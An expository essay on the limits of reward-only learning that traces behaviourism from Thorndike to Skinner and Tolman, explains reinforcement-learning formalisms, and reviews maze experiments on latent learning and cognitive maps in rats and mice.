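# Limits of reward-only learning: evidence for internal models and planning in animals and machines

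## What the reward-only account says and how it can be tested

Behaviourism was a movement in psychology and philosophy that explained what animals and people do by their surroundings and their past, without reference to thoughts or inner experience. It dominated American psychology from about the 1920s until cognitive science rose around 1960. Many behaviourists gave the central role to reward. In their account, an animal tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that turn out well. Computer scientists later used the same principle to train machines. In reinforcement learning, a program receives a numerical reward for its actions, and an algorithm adjusts the program so that it takes highly rewarded actions more often.

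The rival view is that animals, and perhaps some machines, also learn the layout of their world and use that knowledge before they act. If someone blocks the usual route through a maze, a rat that knows the layout could work out a new one, while a rat that has learned only a set of rewarded turns could not. But the two rats may run an unchanged maze equally well, and much of the long dispute between the two views has been about finding experiments that distinguish them.

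### Thorndike and the law of effect

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats and other animals in puzzle boxes and recorded how long they took to get out. They got faster gradually, which he took as a sign that they were forming habits by trial and error. In *Animal Intelligence* (1911), he stated the law of effect. According to this law, when an animal's response to a situation is accompanied or closely followed by satisfaction, the response becomes more firmly connected with the situation, and so more likely when the situation recurs. Discomfort weakens the connection. The greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the greater the change.

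Thorndike defined "satisfying" separately because the law would be empty if the word just meant "whatever strengthens a response". He called a state of affairs satisfying if the animal does nothing to avoid it and often acts to reach or keep it. He also saw that timing matters. He described four boxes whose doors open 1, 5, 50 and 500 seconds after a cat turns a button. He wrote that the cat would learn to escape promptly from the 1-second box soonest, and would almost certainly never learn to do so from the 500-second box.

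Thorndike paired the law of effect with a law of exercise, under which repetition alone strengthens a connection. Without using reward or punishment to favor an act, a trainer can still teach it by getting the animal to perform it much more often than any other. Thorndike argued that these two laws account for all learning, including imitation and reasoning. So although he gave the reward principle its classic form, he did not think that learning always needs reward.

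### Watson, Hull and Skinner

John B. Watson gave behaviorism its name. In *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it* (1913), he described psychology as an objective natural science whose goal is "the prediction and control of behavior". He attacked introspection, in which trained observers report on their own experience. Laboratories had been unable to agree even on whether thought can occur without images, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism*. Watson also disliked guessing at hidden processes in the brain, and even suggested that thinking is silent speech in the vocal tract.

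Textbooks tend to present Watson's views as cruder than they were. Abramson (2013), in *Problems of Teaching the Behaviorist Perspective in the Cognitive Revolution*, points out that Watson wrote about emotion and heredity and accepted verbal reports as data. His well-known boast that he could train any infant for any career usually appears without his accompanying admission that he was going beyond his facts.

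Clark Hull, at Yale, wanted a theory exact enough to predict the probability of each response on each trial. Between stimuli and responses he placed "intervening variables", including habit strength (the strength of the bond between a stimulus and a response), drive (hunger, for example) and incentive. *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* describes how he tied each variable precisely to observable events. On this theory, a trained rat has many connections of different strengths but no mental picture of the maze. Hull also wrote papers that tried to explain knowledge and purpose in terms of habits, and others on how an animal might combine old pieces of behaviour to solve a new problem.

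B. F. Skinner's "radical behaviourism" is the version of the reward-only account that most people now have in mind. His basic unit was the operant, an act such as pressing a bar that an animal at first produces spontaneously. When food follows the act, the animal performs it more often, and a light or tone that regularly precedes the act comes to control it. By rewarding closer and closer approximations, a trainer can shape long and complicated sequences of acts. Skinner compared this process to natural selection, which also works without foresight yet produces results that look designed for a purpose.

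Skinner differed from Watson over private events, such as thoughts and feelings. Watson wanted to exclude introspection because science needs observations that several people can agree on. The Association for Contextual Behavioral Science's *Behaviorism and Private Events* explains that Skinner thought agreement was a poor guarantee of accuracy, since a whole group of observers can share the same bias. He therefore accepted that private events exist and treated them as behaviour that takes place inside the skin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* quotes his objection to inner states, which was "not that they do not exist, but that they are not relevant".

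Skinner had two reasons for not explaining behaviour by inner states. First, explaining an outward act by an inner one only replaces one piece of unexplained behaviour with another. Second, if the environment lawfully determines the inner state, and the inner state lawfully determines the act, then some law must connect the environment to the act directly. Facts about the inner state may clarify that law but cannot change it. Critics reply that behaviour depends on how a person represents the past. In their example, years of reward for eating ice cream have no effect on someone who does not recognise the thing in front of them as ice cream. Skinner's argument is sound, but it does not guarantee that anyone could find the law without studying the inner state.

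### The three claims

The reward-only account of learning consists of three claims:

1. Learning needs reward.
2. What an animal learns is a tendency to respond in a certain way to a certain situation.
3. Outward behaviour is all that a science of learning needs to go by.

Hull held the claim about reward most firmly, since habits in his main theory grow only when a response reduces a need. Skinner gave reinforcement the same role in his account of operants, but he also accepted Pavlov's conditioning, in which a dog comes to salivate at a bell because the bell has regularly come with food. Edwin Guthrie, a behaviourist of Hull's generation, rejected the claim and thought that a stimulus and a response become connected just by occurring together. Watson's statement of his aims does not mention reward.

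The behaviourists agreed more about tendencies to respond. Thorndike, Watson, Guthrie and Hull all described learning as connecting responses to situations. Skinner preferred to talk about how often a response occurs and what controls it, but the difference matters little here. Edward Tolman, who also counted himself a behaviourist, disagreed. He thought that rats learn maps, and his maze experiments became the main evidence against the view that they learn only responses.

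The claim about outward behaviour has a weak and a strong reading. The weak reading is that any statement about an animal's mind must be tested against behavioural evidence. Hardly any experimenter disputes this, which is why the psychologist Henry Roediger could suggest in *What Happened to Behaviorism* (2004) that behaviourism had won, since cognitive psychologists also study button presses and recalled words. The strong reading adds that a science of learning can explain behaviour without referring to inner states. Watson leaned towards this view and Skinner defended it at length, but Hull had already moved partly away from it by using intervening variables.

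None of these men held all three claims without qualification, though Skinner came close. The claims are also independent of one another. An animal might learn without reward but learn only responses, as Guthrie believed. An animal or a program might also learn only from reward and still form an internal map.

### Reinforcement learning and its vocabulary

The mathematics of reinforcement learning makes these positions exact enough to calculate with. An agent (an animal, say, or a program) is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. Its policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. A value function is a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a state or an action. For a state *s* under a given policy, the true value is the expected sum

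V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards to come and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

An agent could estimate V(s) by waiting to see everything that follows, but the wait may be long. The temporal-difference update avoids it. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s′* and receives reward *r*, it computes a prediction error δ and shifts the old estimate by a fraction α of that error:

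δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The fraction α is the learning rate. The estimate for the next state, V(s′), stands in for all the rewards that have not yet arrived, so value spreads backwards one step at a time from the reward to the choices that led to it. This version of the law of effect can handle delays like those in Thorndike's slow boxes. Brief bursts of activity in dopamine neurons also resemble δ closely enough that many neuroscientists think these cells carry out temporal-difference learning (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017, *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*). Defenders of reward-based learning can therefore now point to a mechanism that Thorndike could only guess at.

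A learner that stores values in this way and acts on them is model-free. A model-based learner stores something else: for each state and action, which state is likely to come next, and how much reward comes with it. That information is a world model. From it the learner can compute the value of an action when it needs to, as the immediate reward plus the value of the likely next states:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

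Here P(s′|s,a) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to *s′*, and the sum runs over all possible next states. Planning means choosing in this way, by working out the consequences of the alternatives before acting. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) describes planning as searching a tree whose root is the present situation and whose branches are possible futures. The tree soon becomes too large for anyone's working memory. Stored values don't require this search, but they go out of date.

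There is an intermediate kind of learner. Peter Dayan showed that one can split a value into two parts: a table M of how much time the agent can expect to spend in each future state, and a list *w* of what each of those states is worth. Multiplying and adding gives the value:

V(s) = Σ M(s,s′) w(s′)

The table M is a successor representation. An agent can learn it by a temporal-difference rule much like the one above, with visits to states in place of rewards.

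### A worked example

A maze has one junction, where the left corridor leads to food worth 10 and the right corridor to water worth 4. Three learners have run the maze until their value estimates have settled. Each takes the corridor with the higher estimated value, so all three go left, but then the food becomes worthless.

The model-free learner, with a learning rate of 0.5 and no discounting (γ = 1), starts with a value of 10 for the choice "left" and 10 for the left corridor. The choice itself brings no reward, so the value of "left" can move only towards the current value of the corridor. On the first visit, the corridor is still worth 10 when the learner enters it, so the error at the junction is 0 + 10 − 10 = 0 and "left" stays at 10. At the end of the corridor the learner finds food worth nothing, and the corridor's value drops to 5. On the next visit, the error at the junction is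 0 + 5 − 10 = −5, so the value of "left" falls by half of that, to 7.5.

| Visit | "Left" before | Corridor before | "Left" after | Corridor after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.25 | 3.125 | 0.625 |

After four disappointing visits, the value of "left" has fallen below that of "right", which is 4, so the learner switches on the fifth visit. Tasting the spoiled food in its home cage would not have changed either stored value, because neither records that the corridor leads to food.

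The model-based learner has that record, so once it learns that the food is worthless, it computes 0 for "left" and 4 for "right" and goes right on the next run. The successor learner also goes right, but with a shorter calculation. Its table has a 1 for food in the "left" row, and the worth of food in its list has changed from 10 to 0, so "left" comes to 1 × 0 = 0.

In the next test, the food is worth 10 again and all three learners have gone back to going left. The experimenter changes the left corridor so that it ends in an empty room, places the animal directly in the corridor to discover this, and then returns it to the start. The model-based learner replaces one entry in its model, "the corridor leads to food", recomputes, and goes right. The successor learner corrects its row for the corridor, but its row for "left" still has a 1 for food, which only a new run from the junction can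 change. It computes 1 × 10 = 10 and goes left. The model-free learner also goes left, because its value for "left" is still 10.

Russek and colleagues obtained the same pattern in simulations of larger grid mazes. Their successor learner immediately found the shortest path to a newly placed reward, but it walked up to a new barrier instead of taking the detour. They compared it with a learner that used stored values and could also look one step ahead. Looking one step ahead would have been enough to pass in a maze as short as the one above, but in the larger mazes this learner failed both tests. No parameter setting lets a learner pass a test that it failed in the simulations.

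Two things make real experiments harder to interpret. First, a learner that mainly stores values can update them between trials by replaying old experience or by generating imagined experience from a model, a scheme that the computer scientist Richard Sutton called Dyna. With enough replay, it can pass tests that plain model-free learning fails. Second, people and animals may actually use the successor representation. Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025), in *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, cite much behavioural and neural evidence for this, though nobody yet knows how people and animals acquire the representation. But in a 2026 maze study, *Adaptive integration of model-based and model-free strategies in human reinforcement learning*, mixtures of model-free and model-based learning accounted for people's choices better than successor learners did.

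The example also bears on Skinner's argument about the middle link. All three learners have the same history of actions and rewards and behave identically until the change, after which their behaviour differs. An observer who knew only that shared history could not have predicted which would go right. Skinner could correctly reply that the learners must have differed from the start and that enough tests of their behaviour would reveal the difference, but that difference is in what each learner stores.

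### What counts as a world model

Before the food changed, a theorist could have predicted every choice the three learners made by assuming either that they all had a map of the maze or that they all acted from habit. Correctly predicting an animal's behavior is therefore weak evidence about its internal workings unless rival accounts predict different behavior.

The same doubt applies to a learner's own predictions. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) describe a program that predicts the next board position in tic-tac-toe perfectly by looking up the sequence of moves in a table. They argue that it would be unhelpful to say this program has a model of the game. Some other researchers treat accurate performance as a sign of a world model, but Li and colleagues look inside the network, partly because the useful question is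 often whether good performance will carry over to situations unlike those in training.

Their definition divides a neural network at some intermediate layer. Let α turn the state of the world *w* into the network's input, and let f₁ be the part of the network that turns the input into internal activity. Let φ be a simplified description of the world, such as the position of a robot vacuum cleaner on a floor plan. The internal activity contains a world model if some simple function *g*, usually a linear one, recovers the description from it:

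φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

The function *g* has to be simple, because a complicated one could compute the description itself. Li and colleagues also exclude cases where an equally simple function could get the description directly from the input, since then the network need not have learned anything. This matters for language models because statistics about which words occur together already contain rough information about geography, so a map of the world found inside such a model may already have been in its data.

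Li and colleagues' definition covers only the present state of the world, and they leave the effects of actions to later work. A planner must also predict those effects, such as what would happen if it turned left, and it can't do so just from knowing where it is. A network could therefore meet the definition and be unable to plan.

### Three kinds of test

Latent learning is learning that has no immediate use and shows in behavior only when it becomes useful. To test for it, an experimenter lets an animal explore a maze that contains no reward, later adds food, and measures how quickly the animal uses what it saw. Under the temporal-difference rule, if every value starts at zero and every reward is zero, then δ = 0 + γ × 0 − 0 = 0 at every step, so exploration does not change a purely model-free learner. If animals that explored the maze do better than animals new to it, that is evidence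 against the claim that learning needs reward, provided nothing in the exploration was itself rewarding. This result would not distinguish a model-based learner from a successor learner, because both learn the layout without reward.

In a revaluation test, the experimenter changes the value of an outcome, for instance by feeding the animal one food until it wants no more, and then observes its choices. The experimenter gives no food during the observation, because a model-free learner could correct its values when the food proved less rewarding than expected, as in the table above, and relearning could not be told from foresight. An immediate change of choice shows that the animal has stored some link between the act and its particular outcome, which is evidence against the claim that it has learned only a tendency to respond. It does not show that the animal plans, because the successor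 learner also passes this test. To rule that learner out, an experimenter has to change the route and leave the reward alone, as in the empty room example. Failure is also hard to interpret, because an animal that has a model may still act from habit after long practice. Dolan and Dayan describe experiments in which rats and people, after extended training, no longer adjusted their behavior when an outcome lost value.

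Both of these tests infer what is inside the animal from its behaviour. In a causal intervention, researchers change an internal state directly, with a lesion or a drug in a brain or by overwriting some of the activity in an artificial network, and check whether behaviour changes as predicted. Li and colleagues give an example from a network that Alec Radford and co-workers trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its artificial neurons turned out to track whether the review was favourable. When the researchers fixed that neuron at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they fixed it at one, it wrote positive text.

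The second step matters because finding information in a network does not show that the network uses it. Half of its internal activity might contain a perfect map while the output depends only on the other half. An intervention can settle whether the information is used, but the prediction must be specific, because almost any damage to a brain or a network will change its behaviour. If overwriting a stored "food on the left" with "food on the right" makes the animal or the program turn right and leaves the rest of its behaviour intact, an explanation that mentions only past rewards is incomplete.

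## Rats that learned a maze before there was food in it

Hugh Blodgett, a student of Tolman's at the University of California, Berkeley, named latent learning in 1929. He ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with six choice points, each with one way forward and one blind alley, and counted their wrong turns. Doors kept the rats from going back. One group found food in the goal box from the first day, another from the third and another from the seventh. Until then, the two later groups ate only in their home cages, about two hours after each run.

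Tolman described Blodgett's results in *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men* (1948). The rats' wrong turns hardly decreased while they found no food in the maze, but fell steeply in the days right after their first meal there. Blodgett concluded that the rats had learned a good deal on the earlier runs without showing it.

Tolman and Charles Honzik repeated the experiment in 1930 with a longer maze of 14 T-shaped units. One group always found food at the end, one never did, and one found it only from day 11. Ormrod (2008) notes that rats without food also improved somewhat, though much less than the others. The late group first ate in the maze at the end of its eleventh run. On day 12 it did as well as the rats that had eaten there every day, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, and in Ormrod's account it then overtook them.

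By day 12, the rats that always found food had eaten in the goal box eleven times and the late group once. If each meal strengthened the turns that led to it, one meal must have strengthened them as much as eleven did. Plain temporal-difference learning, with food as the only reward, explains this even less well, because value moves back one step per run and would take about 14 rewarded runs to reach the first junction. Crediting every turn of a run at once would remove that delay, but then the rats that always found food should have mastered the maze by day 2, and they improved only gradually.

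### What the behaviourists answered

This reasoning assumes that the late group got no reward during its first ten days, which behaviourists doubted. After each run, someone took the rat out of the maze and back to the cage where it would later eat. The handling, or simply getting out of the maze, may have been a small reward, which would explain why rats without food improved at all. Philip Jensen (1957), in *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning*, adds that when a psychologist named Reynolds repeated Blodgett's experiment, the rats clearly improved before any food appeared. Rats can learn to avoid blind alleys in as little as fifteen minutes.

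If the early runs carried a small reward, Hull's theory could explain the sudden drop in errors. In that theory, the tendency to make a response depends on the strength of the habit multiplied by the drive. Paul Meehl and Kenneth MacCorquodale proposed that on the early runs the habit of taking the correct path becomes slightly stronger than the habit of entering the blind alley. Once the rat has found food, the sight of the maze arouses an extra drive for food, which multiplies the small difference. If the two habits have strengths of 0.3 and 0.2, for example, a drive of 1 makes the tendencies differ by 0.1, which ordinary variation in the rat's behavior might hide. A drive of 5 makes them differ by 0.5, and the rat suddenly makes few mistakes.

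*The Nature of Reinforcement & Its Effects On Acquisition* explains that when one of Hull's predictions failed, he changed the relations between his variables or added new ones. In the final version of his theory, from 1952, the size of a reward no longer affected how fast a habit grows, only incentive, which multiplies the habit. Under this version, a rat whose only reward was release from the maze would learn the turns as fast as a rat that found food, and would start to use them as soon as it found food too.

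This explanation fits the data only if being picked up counts as a reward, which few people would have said before the experiment. One check is to apply Thorndike's definition of a satisfying state, under which rats that like being picked up should act to bring it about. Another is to study animals that nobody handles. Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, connected a mouse's home cage to a labyrinth of tunnels and let the mouse come and go for a night without any handling or training. Thirsty mice learned the ten-choice route to a single water port deep inside after fewer than ten drinks.

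So animals can learn a maze this fast without anyone handling them. A behaviourist could still answer that mice find exploring rewarding, and that may be true. But if every new corner counts as a reward, no experiment on a freely exploring animal could show learning without reward, and the claim that learning needs reward has little content.

Other behaviourists explained learning without reward. Guthrie never wrote about these experiments, but Philip Jensen points out that under Guthrie's theory, rats with and without food should do equally well, because both leave each section of the maze by the correct door. The steep fall in errors after the first meal contradicts this. Jensen tested the psychologist M. R. Denny's idea that a stimulus attracts an animal less the longer the animal is exposed to it. On this view, a rat shut in beside a blind alley would soon tire of the alley and avoid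 it, without needing a map or a reward.

Jensen let rats explore a maze with blind alleys for six hours over two days and then put food in it. These rats did better than a control group that had spent the time in a smaller maze. In a second experiment he closed off the blind alleys during exploration, and in a third he used a maze of joined hexagons that had none. The explorers did no better than the controls in either experiment. Jensen took the hexagon result as evidence against mental maps, since a rat that knew the layout should have found the food sooner. But the test was not very demanding, because a rat without a map loses less by choosing badly when many routes lead to the food.

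Results also varied between laboratories. The psychologist Donald Thistlethwaite listed 76 references on latent learning in a 1951 review, and Philip Jensen counted at least 30 more studies by 1957. All but a few of the experiments in which rats ran or explored a maze before any food appeared gave results like Blodgett's. Other experimenters let well-fed or thirsty rats run past food and later made them hungry. These experiments were the most direct test of whether a rat remembers what it saw and where, but their results contradicted one another badly.

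Little of this reached students. In *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, Robert Jensen (2006) reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks published between 1948 and 2004. Some treated the experiments as unequivocal proof that learning needs no reinforcement, and said behavioural theories could not explain them. Some presented Skinner as a stimulus-response theorist who thought all learning required reinforcement. The books usually accepted the cognitive map without question and offered it as the only explanation. Abramson found that introductory books omit the neobehaviourists, Hull's generation, so their readers would not know that Hull's followers had an explanation for the results.

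The Tolman and Honzik result is still evidence against one version of the reward-only account, in which each reward strengthens the acts before it and behaviour directly reveals how strong they are. It is much weaker evidence against a theory that separates what an animal has learned from its motivation to use that learning. Tolman and, in his later work, Hull both made that separation but disagreed about what the animal had learned, and counting wrong turns in an unchanged maze could not settle that disagreement.

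### The sunburst maze

In 1946 Tolman, Benbow Ritchie and Donald Kalish published a test of whether rats learn where the food is or only how to get there. *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* (Kim, 2022) describes the experiment and the attempts to repeat it. A rat crossed a round table and entered a high-walled alley on the far side. From there the route turned left, right and right again, and ended at a food box well to the right of the table. The rest of the maze had no walls, so the rat could look around. The only light in the room was a 5-watt lamp near the food.

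The rats spent two days getting used to the maze, then made five full runs over the next two. On the fifth day the experimenters blocked the alley and attached 18 new paths that radiated from the table, ten degrees apart. Path 6 pointed straight at where the food had been. Paths 9 and 10 were closest to the old alley. A rat would enter the alley, find it blocked, and come back and explore. The test ended when it followed one of the new paths to the end.

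Three rats made no choice within the six minutes allowed. Of the other 53, about 19 (36 per cent) took path 6, compared with about three expected by chance. Only 9.5 per cent took path 9 or 10, which a rat should prefer if it had learned to run in the direction of the alley. No rat had run along path 6 before, so no reward could have strengthened the act of taking it. Tolman used the result two years later as part of his case for cognitive maps.

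Other laboratories did not get the same result. In 1947 Gentry, Brown and Kaplan followed the same procedure but made all the paths equally long, whereas six of Tolman's had been shorter because his room was too small. None of their rats took path 6, and 37.5 per cent took path 9 or 10. In 1958 Birch and Korn used the original short paths. Only seven of their twelve rats followed any path to the end, and none of those seven took path 5, 6 or 7. Because so few rats finished, Birch and Korn also counted how often rats entered each path. More than half of the entries were into the four paths around the old alley.

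Tolman's group said that most of their rats missed the shortcut because five runs were too few. Gentry and his co-workers gave rats nine more runs, and still none took path 6. Gentry's group then trained 80 rats in a maze with eight choice points until they averaged 0.35 errors per run. When the experimenters blocked the way and offered ten new paths, 52.5 per cent of the rats took one of the two nearest the old route, which led away from the food, and 5 per cent took the shortcut.

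The lamp is another difficulty, because a rat that had learned to approach the light could reach path 6 or its neighbours without any map. Tolman's group argued against this explanation. In training, the rats ran towards the lamp head-on, whereas on path 6 it stood 50 degrees to one side. If the rats had treated the new view as similar enough to the old one, some should also have taken paths 5 and 7, but few did. Gentry and his co-workers replied that paths 5 and 7 also lead close to the food, so a rat with a map should often pick them too. A sharp peak at path 6 means either that rats can distinguish identical paths ten degrees apart or that the peak was partly luck.

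In 2018, Wilson and Wilson tested people in a virtual-reality version of the maze, with 20 in each condition. With a light at the goal, path 6 was the most popular choice, though only four people took it. When the room was evenly lit and had no lamp, one person took path 6 and seven took path 9 or 10. These results are weak evidence that people cannot form maps, because people probably do not learn exactly where a winding route ends from a short training session, and so fall back on a landmark or on the direction they remember running in.

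In 1967 Young and colleagues found another possible cause of the rats' preference for paths on the side of the food. The preference persisted when they enclosed the maze so that the rats could see nothing outside it. But the trained route had more right turns than left turns. When the experimenters added a left turn before the food to make the numbers equal, the preference for the right disappeared. Tolman could have objected that rats in a closed tunnel had little information from which to build a map.

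Kim judges that the evidence from the sunburst maze favours learned responses over learned places. According to Kim, Tolman seems never to have mentioned the first failed replications and did not use the maze again. One success and several failures do not establish whether rats can compute shortcuts.

### Places, turns and what Tolman meant by a map

The second experiment in Tolman's series used a plus-shaped maze, and many laboratories adopted it. Rats started from either the north or the south arm. For one group the food was always in the same place, so the rats had to turn left from one start and right from the other. For another group the food moved so that the same turn was always correct. Goodman (2021) reports in *Place vs. Response Learning* that rats learned a place much faster than they learned a turn. Tolman's group concluded that orienting towards a goal is the simpler and more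 basic disposition.

Later experiments often found the opposite. After about ten years of dispute, it became clear that either kind of learning can dominate, depending on factors such as the amount of training, what the animal can see around the maze and how agitated it is. This counts against the reward-only account more than against Tolman's, because the reward-only account requires all of an animal's maze learning to consist of responses.

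Scholars disagree about what Tolman meant by a map. Most psychologists and philosophers now read *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men* as an early argument that animals carry an internal representation of their surroundings. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, thinks this reading projects later ideas onto Tolman, and that Tolman was arguing as one behaviourist against others. Hull and Watson relied on a picture of nerves linking stimulus to movement, which Tolman compared to a telephone switchboard. Tolman, influenced by Gestalt psychology, had for years drawn diagrams of an animal among paths and forces pulling it one way or another. The diagrams displayed the causes of a choice, and Delmore thinks the "maps" were diagrams of the same kind.

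MacCorquodale and Meehl, contemporaries of Tolman, called his maps metaphors in 1954 and thought that they covered gaps in the theory. Tolman barely mentioned the maps in the last twelve years of his career, and he described his theoretical concepts as "merely an aid to thinking". He ended his 1948 article by discussing war, racism and child-rearing, and blamed much human trouble on "narrow" maps. There, at least, the word must be figurative, because prejudice doesn't involve finding one's way around a physical space.

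Tolman also wrote that something like a map "gets established in the rat's brain", which is a problem for Delmore's reading. Delmore treats this as loose imagery, and Tolman did hedge nearly every such phrase with "like", but a reader in 1948 could fairly have taken the sentence literally. Delmore argues more convincingly that Tolman never said what such a map contains or how an animal uses it to find a route, so Tolman's theory made few predictions that a rival theory could not also make. That changed only when other researchers looked for the map in the brain.

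### Place cells, replay and shortcuts

In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported that some neurons in the rat hippocampus, now called place cells, fire mainly when the animal is in one part of its surroundings. O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel argued in 1978 that the hippocampus holds a map of space. Delmore notes that they said their map was meant to exist in the brain, while Tolman's apparently was not.

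Place cells can also fire when the animal is somewhere else. During rest and sleep, groups of them fire in the order in which the animal would pass through their places, but much faster than it could run, which is called replay. In 2013 Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster reported that when a rat was about to run to a remembered food site in an open arena, its place cells often fired in a sequence that traced a path from where it stood to that site. This looks like planning, since the path appears before the rat takes it. But replay might also update stored values between runs, as in Sutton's Dyna, and a sequence that comes before a choice need not cause it.

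Interventions give stronger evidence. Goodman reviews many experiments linking place learning to the hippocampus and turn learning to the dorsolateral striatum. In 1996, Mark Packard and James McGaugh trained rats to find food from one arm of the plus maze, then started them from the opposite arm. After a week of training, most rats went to where the food had been, but after two weeks most made the turn they had learned. Numbing the hippocampus at the first test removed the rats' preference for the place. Numbing part of the striatum at the second test made them go back to the place, so they still remembered where the food was when they turned by habit.

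*Modulation of place cells using targeted stimulation with bidirectional microelectrode arrays* (2026) reports that stimulating place cells made mice learn a route faster. This links the cells to learning, but it does not show that the mice were using an internal map, because a general boost to learning or attention might have the same effect.

The sunburst maze failed to establish that rats could take shortcuts, but a later study tested for shortcuts in mice with better controls. In *Shortcutting from self-motion signals reveals a cognitive map in mice*, Xu, Girardi-Schappo and colleagues (2024) hid food in one of 100 holes in the floor of a round arena 120 centimetres across. They washed and turned the floor between trials to remove scent trails, and mice walked in directly from their home cage. When the entrance changed from trial to trial, eight mice did not learn where the food was,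 although they could have used shapes on the walls to locate it. When the entrance stayed the same, the average time to reach the food fell from 255 seconds on the first trial to 7 seconds on the fourteenth, and paths shrank from 18 times the direct distance to 1.4 times.

The mice were keeping track of their own movement rather than using the shapes on the walls. When the experimenters moved the entrance to the other side of the arena, the mice went to the spot in the same direction and at the same distance from the new entrance as the food had been from the old one. This makes the lamp problem of 1946 much less of a worry here. Xu and colleagues then trained mice to find food at one site and afterwards at a second. In a test with no food, the mice went straight from the second site to the first, along a route they had not practiced.

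A list of rewarded responses does not contain the direct line from the second site to the first, but a mouse could compute it from only two stored journeys, one from the entrance to each site. Suppose the first site is 70 centimetres ahead of the entrance and 30 to the left, and the second is 40 ahead and 30 to the right. Subtracting the second journey from the first gives 30 ahead and 60 to the left, which leads from the second site to the first. Xu and colleagues call this a cognitive map. The mouse combines spatial knowledge in a new way, though it need not know anything about the ground between the sites.

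In a maze with walls, heading straight for the goal may lead to a dead end, so an animal has to know which passages connect. *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments* describes eight mice that learned four mazes in turn. The researchers designed one maze to distinguish as sharply as possible between an animal that uses the maze's structure and one that just heads towards the goal. The mice took fewer and fewer unnecessary steps in every maze, and they improved most in that one. This is better evidence that the animals knew the layout than the open arena can give, although the mice learned each maze while working for rewards.

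### A table of where exploring leads

Latent learning depends on how the animal explored, which a simple theory that rats learn a map of the maze would not predict. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (Menezes, Zeng and Cheng, 2026) starts from two older studies of rats. In one, Karn and Munn let some rats explore a maze for five days and ended each visit when the rat reached the place where food would later be. They gave other rats the same amount of time in the maze but removed them from wherever they happened to be. When food appeared, the rats whose visits had ended at its future location learned fastest, followed by the other explorers and then by rats that had not explored.

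In the other study, Sutherland and Linggard trained rats to swim to a platform hidden just under the surface of a pool. Rats that had already been placed on the platform at its correct location learned quickly. Rats that had been placed on it at a wrong location were at first slower than rats new to the pool, but overtook the newcomers once they had found the correct location. If their earlier time in the pool had given them only a neutral map, they should not have started at a disadvantage, so they had apparently also learned to expect the platform in a particular place.

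Menezes and colleagues simulated such experiments with a successor representation, a table of how often each place tends to follow each other place. One agent explored a ten-by-ten grid or a copy of Tolman's 14-unit maze for 50 trials without reward, then had 50 trials in which reaching the goal earned 5 points. A comparison agent had only the rewarded trials. During the unrewarded trials, the exploring agent did not get consistently better at reaching the goal. Once the reward appeared, it improved faster than the comparison agent, much as the rats did in 1930.

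The table stores how often the agent's past behavior took it on to each place, not which places connect. Suppose an agent is two steps from the future goal, with a discount of 0.9 per step. If it always walks on to the goal, the table entry for the goal is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If at each step it has an even chance of wandering off until the trial ends, the entry is 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.20. When the goal becomes worth 5, the first agent at once computes a value of about 4 for its position, and the second about 1. Both explored without reward, but the first gets a clearer signal of which way to go.

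One-way doors like those in Tolman's mazes also helped the simulated agent by keeping it from going back and forth. The pattern held whether the agent chose its moves by one common rule or another, and whether it identified places by a label or by an image. In the trials that ended at a particular place, Menezes and colleagues made the agent repeatedly replay staying there, to imitate the time that real rats spent shut in the goal box. This was a reasonable choice, but it raises the table's entry for that place and so accounts for part of the advantage of targeted exploration.

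The model fully supports neither Tolman nor Hull. It learns before any reward arrives, contrary to the claim that learning needs reward. But it learns through the same kind of small corrections as a habit, based on what the animal happened to do, and it never works through alternative routes in advance. A present-day associationist could accept nearly all of it. Tolman and Honzik's rats may therefore have had something much closer to a list of expectations than to a map they could use to plan a new route.

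### Mice without a hippocampus

A group at the California Institute of Technology has tried to measure how much a mouse knows before its first reward. Their maze has two layers of eleven corridors each, set crosswise and separated by a sheet with holes in it. The experimenters can make 2¹²¹ mazes by changing the holes. In *Mice in the Manhattan Maze* (Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues, 2024), thirsty mice ran between two water ports on a route with nine decisions. The 28 normal mice learned the first route in about ten round trips. Their first journey back took about half as long as their first journey out, though they had never run the route in that direction.

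On the second day the mice learned new mazes in about three round trips. The experimenters gave some of the new routes the same order of turns as the old one and others a different order, and the mice learned both kinds almost equally fast. So they had learned something more general than a sequence of turns, about this kind of maze or perhaps about how to search it.

In *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus*, Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues (2026) fitted computational models to the behaviour of mice new to the maze. The models suggest that much of the learning takes place before the first reward, while the animal builds a model of the maze. Within a few hours, the mice also came to favour a correct decision far from any reward. This matches Blodgett's finding, but experimenters can now estimate what the animal learned during exploration as well as infer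 it from a later drop in errors. The estimate still depends on the models, and a learner with a successor table would also gain information before the first reward.

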